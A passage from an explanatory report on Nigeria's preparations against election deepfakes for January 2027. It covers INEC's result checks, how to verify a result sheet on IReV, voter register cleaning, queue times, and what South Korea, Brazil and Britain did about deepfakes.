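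Opponents of broad offences point to how the authorities already use section 24. Davidson Iriekpen describes one case in *Cybercrimes Act as Weapon Against Journalism* (THISDAYLIVE, 2026). Police arrested Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter at the Foundation for Investigative Journalism, in May 2024 after he reported that a presidential aide had paid a restaurant 147 million naira to build classrooms. They held him for more than a week, the first four days without outside contact, and later filed 12 charges, including one alleging that his reporting had put an official in fear of death. In November 2026 a court sent him to prison to await a bail hearing on 1 December.

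His case is one of several:

- In September 2024, prosecutors charged four journalists under sections 24 and 27 (the latter covers attempts and helping others) over reports of alleged fraud involving a bank's chief executive, according to CPJ.
- In October 2025, prosecutors charged Friday Alefia over "false" reports that accused a lawmaker of offences including electoral fraud. CPJ's *Friday James Alefia* records that he pleaded not guilty and that the court sent him to prison.
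- The Department of State Services, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, charged the former presidential candidate Omoyele Sowore for calling Tinubu a criminal on X and Facebook. The judge granted bail but barred him from making inflammatory statements, as The Guardian Nigeria's *Sowore arraigned over alleged cybercrime* reports.
- Around the end of June 2026, police in Akwa Ibom State arrested Ewa Okpo, the PDP's spokesman there, over alleged defamation and cyberstalking in social media posts. About four months earlier they had declared a spokesman for another opposition party wanted over similar allegations concerning the state governor, allAfrica reported.

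None of these cases concerned a deepfake. The charges do not establish whether the reports were accurate, and some could contain serious errors. But all the arrests and charges came after the 2024 amendment that was supposed to narrow the offence, so the new wording alone has not stopped officials from responding to criticism with criminal complaints. Months of hearings and time in prison can silence a reporter even if the case eventually fails.

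The danger is greatest with leaked recordings. A politician caught discussing fraud could call the recording a deepfake and ask the police to arrest whoever published it. A new offence would make the threat of arrest more credible, particularly if the police could not reliably test the recording. Emmanuel's rule would protect the journalist if officers followed it, but it is one official's policy statement and a court may never hear of it.

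At the regulators' meeting, some participants complained that people who spread misinformation faced too few consequences. Others asked how to stop governments from using cybercrime laws to suppress speech during elections. The Alor and Eweje proceedings recommend the least restrictive measure that would work. They rely on a framework, adopted by West African governments in September 2025, that favours media literacy over criminal punishment.

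Requiring parties to label AI-made content would be a milder step than creating a new crime. An anonymous forger would ignore the rule, but it could discourage parties from passing off AI-made crowds as real support. INEC may not need the National Assembly to impose it, because section 99 of the Electoral Act requires candidates and parties to campaign according to the commission's rules. Breaking the rule would not by itself be grounds for overturning a result, so INEC would have to rely mainly on publicity and pressure. If INEC issued the rule in early December, less than six weeks of presidential campaigning would remain.

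## What other safeguards has INEC listed?

Most of the other safeguards INEC has listed concern how the vote is run. INEC has far more control over its own devices, staff and records than over what people post. Several of the measures would help a little against fakes, but only the public display of result sheets lets an ordinary voter expose one directly.

| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | Use against fakes |
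|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on results | Errors and altered figures | Fewer genuine mistakes for people to misrepresent |
| Result images on IReV | Changes between polling unit and collation | Exposes forged result sheets, but not cloned voices |
| Mock election and technology audit | Equipment failure | Fewer missing images on election night |
| Cybersecurity | Break-ins and lost data | Makes it harder to post a fake on INEC's own website |
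| Register cleaning | Duplicate and false registrations | Can remove AI-made photographs from the register |
| More BVAS devices and temporary staff | Queues and breakdowns | Very little |
| Risk tool | Violence | Could help police judge a false report of an attack |

### Automatic checks on results

In September 2026, Amupitan told the editors' conference in Enugu that INEC had begun using AI to scan election result records for discrepancies and administrative errors before "final validation", Innocent reported. International IDEA's case study, on the Arizona State University website, says the AI compares the result on a polling unit's paper sheet with the figure sent to IReV, before the first collation centre adds it to any others. If the sheet showed 121 votes for a party and the presiding officer had typed 112, the software should flag the difference. INEC was already introducing this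 system when International IDEA wrote the study in early 2026.

Amupitan said people would audit every automated check. INEC has not disclosed which official receives a flag, how quickly they must decide or whether party agents learn of it. Its procedure for suspected duplicate voters is clearer, as the system records the time of each decision and the name of the officer who made it. A similar record for results would be valuable in an election petition.

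INEC has published no accuracy figure for the software. Even a low error rate would create a lot of work. Nigerians will vote for a president, a senator and a member of the House of Representatives on 16 January, and officers would upload one sheet per contest from each of 176,846 polling units, or about 530,000 sheets. If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, officials would have to clear about 5,300 false alarms while collation centres waited.

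Other checks use simple arithmetic, without AI. Oketola told THISDAYLIVE that the eEC8A, the form into which presiding officers type the scores, blocks the upload if votes outnumber accredited voters or if the parties' scores do not add up to the total of valid votes. This would have stopped the impossible score of 1,219 votes that an officer entered in February's Abuja council elections.

Amupitan went further in London on 12 November, when he promised that an inaccurate polling-unit result "will not go to IReV at all", allAfrica reported. His promise is too strong, because arithmetic can show only that figures are consistent. In an example from the African Democratic Congress (ADC), an opposition party, published by allAfrica, a unit accredits 113 voters and counts 108 ballots. If somebody changed those figures to 740 and 735, the result would contain 627 extra votes and still pass an arithmetic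 check. Comparing the figures with the voter register would catch this at an average unit, which has fewer than 590 registered voters, but not at a large one.

The ADC did not allege that anyone had done this. Its example also requires somebody to alter the accreditation count, which the BVAS device records automatically. Leadership reported that in July Yiaga Africa asked INEC to keep its promise to publish each unit's accreditation figure beside its result sheet. If INEC did so, observers who had watched 113 people vote would notice a figure of 740.

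Blocking bad results also has a drawback, since it leaves gaps on the portal. Civil society groups in EU-SDGN, a European Union programme that supports democratic governance in Nigeria, joined others in asking INEC to clarify the electronic form and the validation behind it. Yiaga asked which result should prevail. PLAC explains that in a dispute, collation officers must consult the original paper sheet, the accreditation data on the device, and the transmitted versions of both. In PLAC's summary, the paper sheet takes priority over the others only when transmission fails.

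### How to check a result sheet against IReV

Suppose a photograph of a presidential result sheet spreads on WhatsApp on the night of 16 January. It appears to come from an invented polling unit, Unit 007 at Hilltop Primary School, where 153 people voted. Somebody has swapped the two leading parties' scores.

A voter or journalist can check the photograph in a few minutes. They note the state, local government area, ward and unit number on the sheet, then open IReV themselves instead of following a link in the message. They select the presidential election, find the same unit and open its image. Selecting the Senate election by mistake would bring up different scores and make a genuine photograph look fake.

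| Entry on the sheet | WhatsApp photograph | IReV image |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited voters | 153 | 153 |
| Party A | 52 | 84 |
| Party B | 84 | 52 |
| Party C | 14 | 14 |
| Valid votes | 150 | 150 |
| Rejected ballots | 3 | 3 |

Both versions add up, so arithmetic alone would not reveal the forgery. The signatures, the stamp and the scores written in words provide further clues, because a forger who changes the figures may forget to change the words.

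A mismatch does not always prove forgery, because a photograph taken before a sheet was corrected would be genuine but would not match the official image. At Kuroko Health Centre in Abuja's February elections, a presiding officer wrote 122 votes for a party instead of 121 and then corrected the sheet, according to Amupitan's account in Business Today. The journalist should ask the party agents who signed the sheet what happened before accusing anyone of forgery.

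The method does not work until the image is on the portal. Where there is no network, the BVAS device stores the encrypted result and sends it once the presiding officer reaches coverage on the way to the ward collation centre, Oketola said. In a remote area this could take hours. Until then, a journalist can only call the photograph unverified, not false. If the image never arrives, the best substitute is photographs that rival parties' agents took at the polling unit. Because the agents have opposing interests, matching photographs from both sides are good evidence.

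Some polling units may be missing from the IReV portal. After INEC's mock election in November, Yiaga reported that IReV listed 176,846 units, 453 fewer than INEC's official figure of 177,299. It also found 47 fewer wards on IReV than in INEC's records, allAfrica reported. One of the lists may be out of date, but if the missing units are real, their voters may be unable to find their results on IReV.

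Yiaga also wanted stronger controls to prevent uploads before polls close at 2:30 p.m. If the official portal ever publishes a result sheet that early, voters can't dismiss one just because it appears during voting.

Another dispute is over whether the images on IReV are reliable. The ADC examined 37,712 sheets from the mock election and found no visible metadata, which can show when, where and with which camera a picture was taken. The party accepted that this did not prove tampering. Bayode replied that INEC had never promised metadata on the mock sheets, according to NigerianEye's *‘I’d be a fool to remove it’* (2026). Metadata is weak evidence either way, because websites often remove it from genuine pictures and forgers can add false details. It would be more useful for INEC to let auditors compare a sample of public images with the original files and the signed paper sheets, and the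 ADC asked for this kind of access.

### The mock election and the technology audit

The mock election took place, but there is no public evidence that INEC has completed the technology audit.

Amupitan presented the plan for a mock election at a public meeting on the new Electoral Act. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *INEC plans mock presidential poll as Abbas defends hybrid result transmission*, he said BVAS had performed poorly in the 2023 presidential election because INEC had not tested it nationally. By July, INEC was also considering an audit of its technology, according to African Examiner's *NEC Considers Mock Presidential Poll Before 2027 Election* (2026). The audit would check whether backup systems could take over from failed ones, whether outsiders could break in, and how INEC would recover after a disaster. The Guardian Nigeria still described both projects as proposals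 in early November.

The mock election of 28 November covered 17,676 polling units, about a tenth of the national total. Staff accredited voters, counted dummy ballots, completed result sheets and uploaded them. Correspondents for The Sun Nigeria found that BVAS and IReV largely worked, but few people came and some officials or materials arrived late. At two units in Kano, 12 of 1,282 registered voters had taken part by the time the newspaper's correspondent visited. Another Kano unit had sent back a device that kept rejecting its password.

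Yiaga sent observers to 300 units and concluded that BVAS generally worked well. Only 36 per cent of those units had started by 9:30 a.m., an hour after the official opening, allAfrica reported. Some devices failed to scan and upload result sheets after repeated attempts, according to Premium Times. *IPAC accuses INEC of sidelining parties during mock election* (Suleiman, 2026) reports a complaint from the Inter-Party Advisory Council, which represents Nigeria's parties, that INEC had done too little to consult people and educate voters beforehand.

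The exercise was a useful test of whether devices across the country could connect to the portal, which Amupitan said INEC had not tested before 2023, but a much weaker test of whether the portal could handle heavy demand. The 37,712 sheets the ADC examined are about 7 per cent of the number due on 16 January, and Yiaga noted that INEC had chosen some units with few voters and a history of low turnout. INEC does not appear to have published an upload success rate for the exercise.

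A mock election can reveal that a device does not connect, but it is unlikely to show whether a determined attacker could alter a stored result, which is a question for the audit. Yiaga asked for an independent assessment in July, and the ADC was still demanding an independent audit the day after the mock election. INEC has said it is working with the Nigeria Computer Society and the Nigerian Society of Engineers on independent reviews of its AI systems, but it has not published findings from any such review. An audit that began in December would leave little time to repair a serious fault.

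### Cybersecurity

INEC's best-documented cybersecurity work is basic staff training. *INEC Holds Cyber Hygiene Workshop Ahead Of 2027 Elections* (Basah, 2026) describes a two-day course for technical and other key staff, held around March with support from IFES. Lawal Umar, the deputy director who opened it, recommended regular software updates, strong passwords, a second proof of identity at login and data backups.

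These habits could prevent an especially damaging kind of fake, in which an intruder posts a false declaration on INEC's real website or X account. Voters who followed the usual advice to check official channels would find the false declaration there. The intruder would not need to clone anyone's voice, and INEC would have to explain why people should disbelieve its own page.

Oketola said INEC had also strengthened IReV against cyber disruption but gave no technical details. In the mock election, some presiding officers connected their devices through personal phone hotspots, which Yiaga considered a security risk. If the device encrypts the result properly, the phone's owner should not be able to read or alter it in transit, but could still interrupt the connection. A presiding officer whose phone ran out of battery or data could not upload the result.

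### Cleaning the voter register

Software compares voters' biometric records, including their faces, and flags suspected duplicate registrations for INEC's staff. After the registration drive of 2021 and 2022, it flagged more than 2.78 million of about 12.3 million new entries. Voters can complain if an officer removes them from the register.

The removals that Amupitan announced in December total about four million entries. INEC is disciplining 54 personnel over irregularities in ten states and has sent their files to law enforcement, allAfrica reported. Some false entries therefore came from inside the registration system, where a deepfake detector for social media would not find them.

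INEC removed 873 dead voters, far too few to suggest that the register is clean. If only one in 1,000 registered voters died each year, a register the size of the 2023 one would have about 93,000 deaths a year. INEC can remove only the voters whose deaths it can verify, so most of the dead probably remain. They make turnout look lower than it is and give forgers spare names, although BVAS should stop an impostor from voting under one of them.

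INEC also says that AI-generated names and photographs cannot be used to vote, because a real person has to pass the BVAS check. This is convincing for face checks, since nobody should closely match an invented face, but BVAS also accepts fingerprints. Someone who registered their own fingerprints with a synthetic photograph could therefore pass. INEC would then depend on its duplicate search to find any other registration with the same fingerprints. It would also depend on officers using the device every time. Sam Egwu, INEC's commissioner in Plateau State, said that nobody would be allowed to bypass the device, allAfrica reported.

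### Devices, staff and queues

On 25 November, in the same speech that announced the AI Division, INEC said it was buying about 57,000 new BVAS devices, replacing old batteries and providing climate-controlled storage, according to allAfrica. Heat and poor storage had caused some of the malfunctions in 2023. The purchase should bring the stock to 232,846 devices, 56,000 more than the number of polling units on IReV. INEC can use the extra devices in large units and as replacements.

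INEC also lowered the maximum number of registered voters per device from 1,250 to 850, which it expects to reduce accreditation time to between one and two minutes. That reasoning is doubtful, because having fewer voters per device shortens the queue but does not make the device recognise fingerprints faster.

The time each voter takes matters at a busy unit. At 27 per cent turnout, about one point above the 2023 figure, a device with 850 registered voters would serve about 230 people. INEC's *Voter Education & Guidelines* sets voting hours of 8:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. (360 minutes) and lets anyone in the queue at 2:30 vote.

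| Time per voter | Total for 230 voters | Finish after an 8:30 a.m. start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 230 minutes | 12:20 p.m. |
| 2 minutes | 460 minutes | 4:10 p.m. |
| 3 minutes | 690 minutes | 8:00 p.m. |
| 5 minutes | 1,150 minutes | 3:40 a.m. the next day |

To finish on time, the device would have to accredit each voter in about 94 seconds, with no breaks or breakdowns. INEC's range is one to two minutes per voter. Accreditation would finish comfortably on time at one minute each, but almost two hours late at two. The new limit is still a clear improvement, because with 1,250 registered voters, the same turnout at two minutes each would have taken more than 11 hours.

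Most units should cope better, because the average unit is smaller. At 27 per cent turnout, a unit with 590 registered voters would accredit about 160 people, which would take a little over five hours at two minutes each.

The mock election produced mixed evidence on speed. Egwu said accreditation took less than a minute in most Plateau units. Yiaga found that processing took an average of one to two minutes in 68 per cent of the units it observed, but three to five minutes in another 27 per cent. The slower units are worrying because they had few voters to manage. Staff may become faster with practice. Fingerprint recognition has also improved, according to Amupitan, so fewer voters should need a second check by face.

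About 700,000 of the 1.41 million temporary staff will work at the presidential and National Assembly elections, and another 700,000 at the state elections in February. That is roughly four people per polling unit on each day, including any who work at collation centres. Good training could help a little against false stories, since it should mean fewer clumsy corrections on result sheets.

Long queues could also help people who spread rumours. A unit that votes until late afternoon will upload its result hours after its neighbours, so INEC should announce which units are still voting.

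### The risk tool for violence

INEC's Election Risk Management tool identifies polling units and areas vulnerable to violence or other disruption. Amupitan said in November that INEC had carried out a nationwide assessment and given the findings to the security agencies so they could decide where to send personnel. He has not published the list of places or explained how the tool weighs different signs of danger.

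The tool could easily miss violence that a fake sets off. Past clashes and current tensions can show in advance that a district is dangerous, but a false report of an attack might provoke reprisals in a place with no such history. Dauda Garuba, director of the Centre for Democracy and Development, also pointed out that the mock election had not tested INEC's response to insecurity and political violence.

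Ordinary phone calls between INEC and the police may be more useful against such a report. INEC planned the mock election partly so that its state commissioners and the police could test their communication channels and measure emergency response times around polling units. If a video on election day seems to show gunmen at a school, someone who can reach the officer posted there could find out within minutes whether it is true, well before anyone finishes examining the video.

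## What have election authorities elsewhere done?

South Korea, Brazil and the United Kingdom all held elections in 2026 with official plans for deepfakes, and all three have released figures on what those plans achieved. South Korea's election commission looks for deepfakes and asks platforms to delete them. Brazil's electoral court can order a platform to remove one. Britain's Electoral Commission has no such power and concentrates on warning candidates quickly. TechCabal reported that the Philippines made candidates disclose their use of AI and treated deepfakes as an election offence in its May 2025 vote. Figures on what those rules achieved are hard to find.

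### South Korea's deletion requests

In South Korea's 2022 presidential race, the People Power Party used an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, to answer voters' questions. Some of the party's local candidates then used the avatar to fake endorsements from Yoon. The National Election Commission could do little because the law had no penalty for this, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). Lawmakers considered requiring only a label, but eventually banned realistic AI-made campaign material for the 90 days before an election and required a label at other times.

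Since December 2025 the commission has had a team of 440 people working on false information and defamation. They often cannot recognise a fake by eye, so they use Aegis, a detector that the National Forensic Service developed with an electronics institute. When they find a banned post, they ask the platform to delete it. The commission can also warn the person responsible or file a criminal complaint.

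By 20 May 2026, two weeks before the local elections, the commission had requested 8,832 deletions. The authorities had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation. The first complaint concerned Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan. He had posted a fake news report in which an AI-made anchor announced that TIME magazine had chosen him to lead the district, and he withdrew two weeks after the complaint. The case was easy because he had posted the video himself. The candidate Cho Kuk's campaign, by contrast, denied making an AI picture that seemed to show him shopping in a market. The picture had thousands of views before people learned it was fake.

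South Korea's election commission requested the deletion of 388 deepfakes for the 2024 parliamentary election and 10,510 for the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. People were probably making more deepfakes, but the commission may also have searched harder, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase. They may also include fairly harmless material. Officials say they often get complaints asking why the commission is interfering with posts that fans made simply to show their support.

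The police acted much more broadly, and by 27 May they had caught 921 people on suspicion of spreading false election claims of all kinds, Digital Today reported. Enforcement on that scale would be alarming in Nigeria, where prosecutors have already used the cyberstalking law against reporters.

### Brazil's court orders

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections and judges disputes about them. Since 2024 its rules have banned synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person consents, is dead or is fictitious, according to the text in a TSE judgment (2026).

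In March 2026 the court added a ban on posting altered images or voices on social media from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The fake concession that Nigerian regulators imagined in Lagos, 48 hours before the vote, would fall within that period.

A case usually starts when a party or coalition complains. A judge can order urgent removal before the full court considers the case. If the falsehood concerns the voting system itself, judges can act without a complaint, and they must follow the TSE's earlier rulings on identical content, according to training slides from TRE-MT, the electoral court in the state of Mato Grosso. This speeds up the removal of copies. In 2022 the TSE gave platforms two hours to remove copies of material it had already judged false, and allowed for a one-hour limit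 on the eve of the vote, Peduzzi (2022) reported.

New material takes longer because someone must first decide whether it breaks the rules. In a case about a deepfake from Fortaleza's 2024 mayoral race, the TSE (2026) rejected an appeal on 8 May 2026, about 19 months after the vote. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reports that routine removal requests usually get much faster decisions, but that campaign lawyers do not expect rulings in 12 larger investigations until near the 2030 election.

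The same article counts 804 technology-related cases about the presidential race by 21 October 2026, compared with 325 in 2022. Many concerned other matters, such as whether a WhatsApp channel belonged to a campaign. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports on a study that found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020.

The judges disagreed about what counts as a deepfake. At its convention, the Liberal Party had shown an AI-made video of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio. Three rival parties asked the court to act urgently against the video, and on 1 September it refused by four votes to three. The court held that AI-made content is a deepfake only if it could pass for a real recording, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). It also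 held, by five votes to two, that the ban on deepfakes covers only election propaganda.

That ruling came 33 days before the first round of voting. More than 50 other deepfake cases depended on it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026). If INEC issued a deepfake rule in December, Nigerian judges would have about the same amount of time to decide what it meant, without the two years of practice that Brazil's court already had.

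Some Brazilian experts told The Rio Times (2026) that the fines are too low to deter anyone and that it remains unclear how the rules apply to private messaging apps. The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) discusses the risks of reversing the burden of proof in cases about synthetic content. If a journalist had to prove that a leaked recording was genuine, a politician could get it removed because the journalist could not name the source.

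### Britain's three-hour target

The UK's Electoral Commission launched a pilot to look for deepfakes before the elections of 7 May 2026 in England, Scotland and Wales, working with an innovation unit in the Home Office, the interior ministry. The pilot was partly a response to a fake video in Ireland, which the commission cited at the launch. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, the video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was cancelled. She went on to win. The pilot covered audio and video that misled voters about the election process or falsely depicted candidates, and a human analyst had to review every suspected deepfake before the commission acted.

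The UK Electoral Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, gave the results at a panel discussion in October. AI analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these seriously misleading and referred them to the platforms or the police (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

About 7 per cent of the flagged items led to a referral. Some of the other 137 may have been deepfakes that misled nobody, so they were not necessarily mistakes by the software. Reviewing all 147 at 20 minutes each would take 49 hours, which INEC could easily manage if a filter worked as well on Nigerian posts. But the British figures do not show how many deepfakes the AI missed.

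Rangarajan wants the commission to tell candidates about a serious deepfake within three hours of it appearing, because he thinks one takes about that long to go viral. The commission does not wait to find the culprit, which can take weeks or months. Three hours is a target, and Ball's article gives no average time for the pilot. Rangarajan also doubts that his commission is the right body to monitor social media, and would prefer somebody else to do it and share the findings.

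British law gives the commission little help. It is an offence to make false statements about a candidate's character or conduct, but the fact-checking charity Full Fact says it is unclear whether the wording, which dates from 1983, covers deepfakes. When a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party, London's police found it did not meet the legal test for a crime.

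At the end of November the government rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians, arguing that there is no reliable way to tell what is AI-made (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). That argument is good for leaked recordings of private conversations, but weaker in a case like Freeman's, because he could say whether he had changed parties.

### Do platforms comply?

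Platforms removed most of the posts that South Korea's election commission asked them to, but slowly. The commission detected 251,379 illegal posts across four elections from 2022 to 2025, and 11,105 of them, about 4 per cent, were still online when it gave the data to a member of parliament. South Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to remove a post and foreign ones took 13.6 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*.

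About 70 per cent of these posts broke rules on publishing opinion polls and only about 4 per cent were deepfakes, so deepfakes may have come down faster or slower than the average. A few very slow removals could also have raised the average a lot. Still, the figure for foreign platforms is more relevant to Nigeria, where voters mostly use the same ones. If removal took 13.6 days in Nigeria too, a post reported on 3 January would come down on the day of the presidential vote.

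Requests with no legal force can be much less effective. EDMO Ireland's *New report examines if tech companies acted* (2026) describes a study by Aidan O'Brien and Eileen Culloty of how platforms behaved during Ireland's 2025 presidential election. Researchers flagged 85 posts as electoral disinformation, and the platforms acted on 13, about 15 per cent. Only Instagram and TikTok acted on any, according to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026). An official request might have got more attention than one from researchers. The platforms may also have disagreed with the researchers about some of the posts, whereas it is easy to see whether somebody has published a banned poll.

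Meta left up an AI-made video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to make inflammatory remarks about refugees, and insisted that the video broke no rules. Meta's Oversight Board eventually ordered the company to remove it, according to the commentator Monaghan (2026) in *Big Tech is failing our democracy*.

A court order does not guarantee that a platform will comply. In *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, a coalition of parties complained to Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, that Facebook was limiting the reach of the coalition's posts and neglecting its duties on synthetic content and fake accounts. The court imposed 17 requirements on Facebook, with a daily fine for breaking them. After the election, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze voted to fine the company, concluding that it had complied only partly and late.

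Brazil also tries to get commitments before the campaign. TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) requires platforms with more than five million monthly users in the country to file compliance plans. These platforms include AI generators and messaging services with public channels or open groups. Nigeria's code of practice requires only yearly reports.

### Were voters better informed?

Counts of deleted posts do not show whether voters were better informed. A platform could delete 10,000 posts that nobody had read and miss a voice note that reached a million people. South Korean officials admit they struggle to find fakes in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, and WhatsApp poses the same problem in Nigeria.

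British surveys also leave the question open. The think tank Demos found that 30 per cent of voters had seen a deepfake or other AI-made item about a politician before the May elections (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*). Monaghan cites a survey after the elections in which only one in ten had seen a deepfake. Demos asked about a wider range of material, which may explain much of the gap. People are also poor at judging what is AI-made, and those who see a deepfake may not believe it.

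Independent reviewers found that ordinary misinformation still mattered a great deal. Full Fact's biggest investigation of the British campaign was into misleading bar charts in party leaflets, though it also found parties and others using AI imagery in new ways (*From AI videos to dodgy bar charts*, 2026). In Brazil's 2024 local elections, most of the AI content that spread widely was satirical and easy to identify, according to a Getulio Vargas Foundation study cited by The Brazilian Report. That study predates the latest video generators.

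South Korea's election also shows that deletions can do little when the voting itself goes wrong. Some polling stations ran short of ballots on 3 June, and some people could not vote. *From 130% Turnout to Chinese Interference* (Ho and Chen, 2026) traces how the resulting dispute spread to Taiwanese social media and became mixed up with fears of Chinese interference. A team of 440 people could not have fixed the shortage by deleting content, just as a deepfake detector would not have repaired Nigeria's IReV portal in 2023.

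An election authority could measure its effect on voters fairly cheaply by texting a random half of a group of phone users to correct a false claim that the election was postponed, then asking everyone in the group when the election was. None of the three authorities seems to have published such a test.

### What Nigeria shares and lacks

Nigeria's position is closest to Britain's, because neither election commission can order a platform to remove a deepfake and neither country has a specific offence.

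| Feature | South Korea | Brazil | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on election deepfakes | Banned for 90 days before a vote | Banned in election propaganda | None | None |
| Power over platforms | Deletion requests under election law | Court orders with fines | Voluntary requests | Requests, mostly through NITDA |
| Monitoring | 440 staff and a named detector | Mainly complaints to judges | AI filter and human reviewers | NITDA's monitoring room; INEC's own system still planned in May |
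| Speed | 3.5 or 13.6 days on average, all illegal posts | Hours for known copies in 2022; over a year for some appeals | Target of three hours to warn candidates | "Hours or longer", according to NITDA |
| Published results | Requests, platforms and removal times | Case counts and full rulings | Posts scanned, flagged and referred | More than 500 "incidents", undefined |

Most obviously, Nigeria lacks the power to order content removed, but adopting it would be risky. In Brazil, judges decide on removals, and the TSE (2026) publishes its disinformation rulings in a searchable repository, so anyone can check whether the court treats both sides alike. Nigeria's Presidency falsely accused an activist over the fake Tinubu audio within days. An official with the power to order removals that week might have taken down the activist's genuine video as well.

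Publishing case data is much safer and needs no new law. INEC and NITDA could release a weekly list of the items they examined, with their conclusions, what they asked each platform to do and how long the platform took. Nigeria also lacks the single reporting point that Rosemary Ajayi asked for in May.

INEC could copy the British warning system before January. It would need a phone number for each campaign that someone answers at night, and staff to call it as soon as they find a serious fake. The candidate could then issue a denial while INEC was still examining the recording. Calls would also help with a cloned voice on WhatsApp, if a voter or fact-checker sent it to INEC, because they don't require the platform's cooperation. If the recording might be genuine, a warning would also give the politician time to prepare a false denial, so INEC should tell fact-checkers at the same time.

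African guidance is less specific. In August 2025, INEC sent four staff to a regional workshop in Abuja on protecting elections from false information, which International IDEA held with the African Union and a network of West African election commissions. The participants agreed that countries must cooperate because the threats cross borders. INEC's account (2025) includes no target response time and no common format for reporting cases. The West African framework puts media literacy ahead of punishment, which makes it useful guidance on when to avoid an arrest. Britain's three hours is a more practical standard for outsiders to use in judging the AI Division in January, provided INEC records when each fake first appeared and when the commission called the candidate.

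## Are Nigeria's institutions ready?

INEC's critics mostly accept that it takes deepfakes seriously, but they doubt that its AI Division can deal with the problem and that preparation began early enough. They also doubt that anyone is properly monitoring content in Nigerian languages and in private chats, and that voters would believe a correction from INEC.

### Can the AI Division do the job?

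In an editorial on 30 September 2026, republished by allAfrica, the newspaper Daily Trust praised INEC for identifying the threat of synthetic disinformation early but argued that it now had to prove it was prepared. Amupitan had warned editors in Enugu about the threat six days before. The newspaper wanted INEC to anticipate likely attacks and to have national and state communication teams that could answer a damaging falsehood within the same news cycle. It also warned INEC against blaming AI for its own failures. That warning is fair, because officials might find it convenient to blame hackers or false stories if the uploads failed again as they did in 2023.

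Chibuike Mgbeahuruike, an election consultant at the Centre for Democracy and Development, said in Deutsche Welle's report of 25 November (carried by allAfrica) that he was less worried about AI itself than about "the absence of effective accountability for its deployment". He said voters needed to know that independent people had scrutinised the technology.

INEC replies that it is strengthening its capacity to detect fakes, auditing its technology and training its public affairs officers to verify claims and pass them on. These steps may help, but outsiders cannot judge the Division without published results, staff numbers or a budget. The critics have shown only that its capacity is unproven, not that it is inadequate.

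INEC usually denies false claims about itself quickly. It disowned neis.ng the day after the mock election, and in mid-November it rejected a social media report that Amupitan had resigned (Ayobami, 2026, *Amupitan’s resignation report false, misleading*). Neither denial required anyone to examine a suspicious voice or face, so they provide little evidence about the Division.

### What the October forum recommended

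The forum on AI and democracy that Yiaga Africa led in Abuja in October produced the most specific list of what INEC should do. Besides urging INEC to publish its AI governance framework, participants made these recommendations, according to allAfrica:

- INEC should publish a protocol that explains how staff capture, process, verify and collate result sheets, and how they resolve discrepancies.
- Independent experts should audit election technology before the vote.
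- INEC should buy technology transparently and hold its suppliers accountable.
- A person should review every AI alert about a duplicate registration or an odd result before anyone deletes or rejects it.

The participants also wanted political parties to adopt an ethical code for AI, and newsrooms to set up digital forensics desks. They asked platforms to label AI-made political content and respond quickly to impersonation.

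Besides its commitments on the framework and human oversight, INEC promised to use AI to defend its systems against cyberattacks. It also proposed an Electoral Information Integrity Coalition of editors, fact-checkers, civil society groups and telecommunications operators. The report on the outcome document lists no promise from INEC to publish the result-sheet protocol or allow independent audits before the vote. Those two steps would best answer Mgbeahuruike because they would let people outside INEC check its work.

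The coalition could be useful too, since it would include fact-checkers, who often reach a verdict before officials do. But INEC had already proposed a mechanism for coordinating government agencies in May, and does not appear to have explained how the two would work together.

### Did preparation start too late?

Ololajulo, who had asked in March how INEC would answer a viral falsehood in real time, thought a late rebuttal would be useless. He expected parties to prepare fakes for after the vote as well as before it. In his view, Nigerian parties praise INEC when they win and call it compromised when they lose, so a losing party would find false evidence of rigging useful. He also predicted fake INEC press releases about "glitches" on IReV, which would be hard to dismiss because a real glitch could happen on the same night.

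In *How Malicious AI Networks Will Threaten Nigeria's 2027 Elections*, the digital rights advocate Wale Bakare argued that Nigeria had no AI governance framework, no dedicated election cybersecurity unit and no coordinated system for responding to electoral disinformation. He was most concerned about "swarms", networks of bots, fake accounts and deepfake generators that could spread thousands of false stories within minutes.

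Officials can point to work that began earlier. INEC approved the AI Division almost 20 months before the presidential vote, and NITDA has run its monitoring room for three election cycles. According to Alor and Eweje, NITDA also told the regulators' meeting in May that it planned to look for weaknesses in INEC's systems and try to break into them before the elections. Bakare therefore understated the preparations, but he was right about coordination, which the agencies were still discussing in May.

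INEC started early but has been slow to deliver. About six months before the vote, the Division had still not launched a major programme, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it’s unprepared* (2026). In March, Ololajulo recommended that INEC form alliances with technology companies, but these became public pledges only in October.

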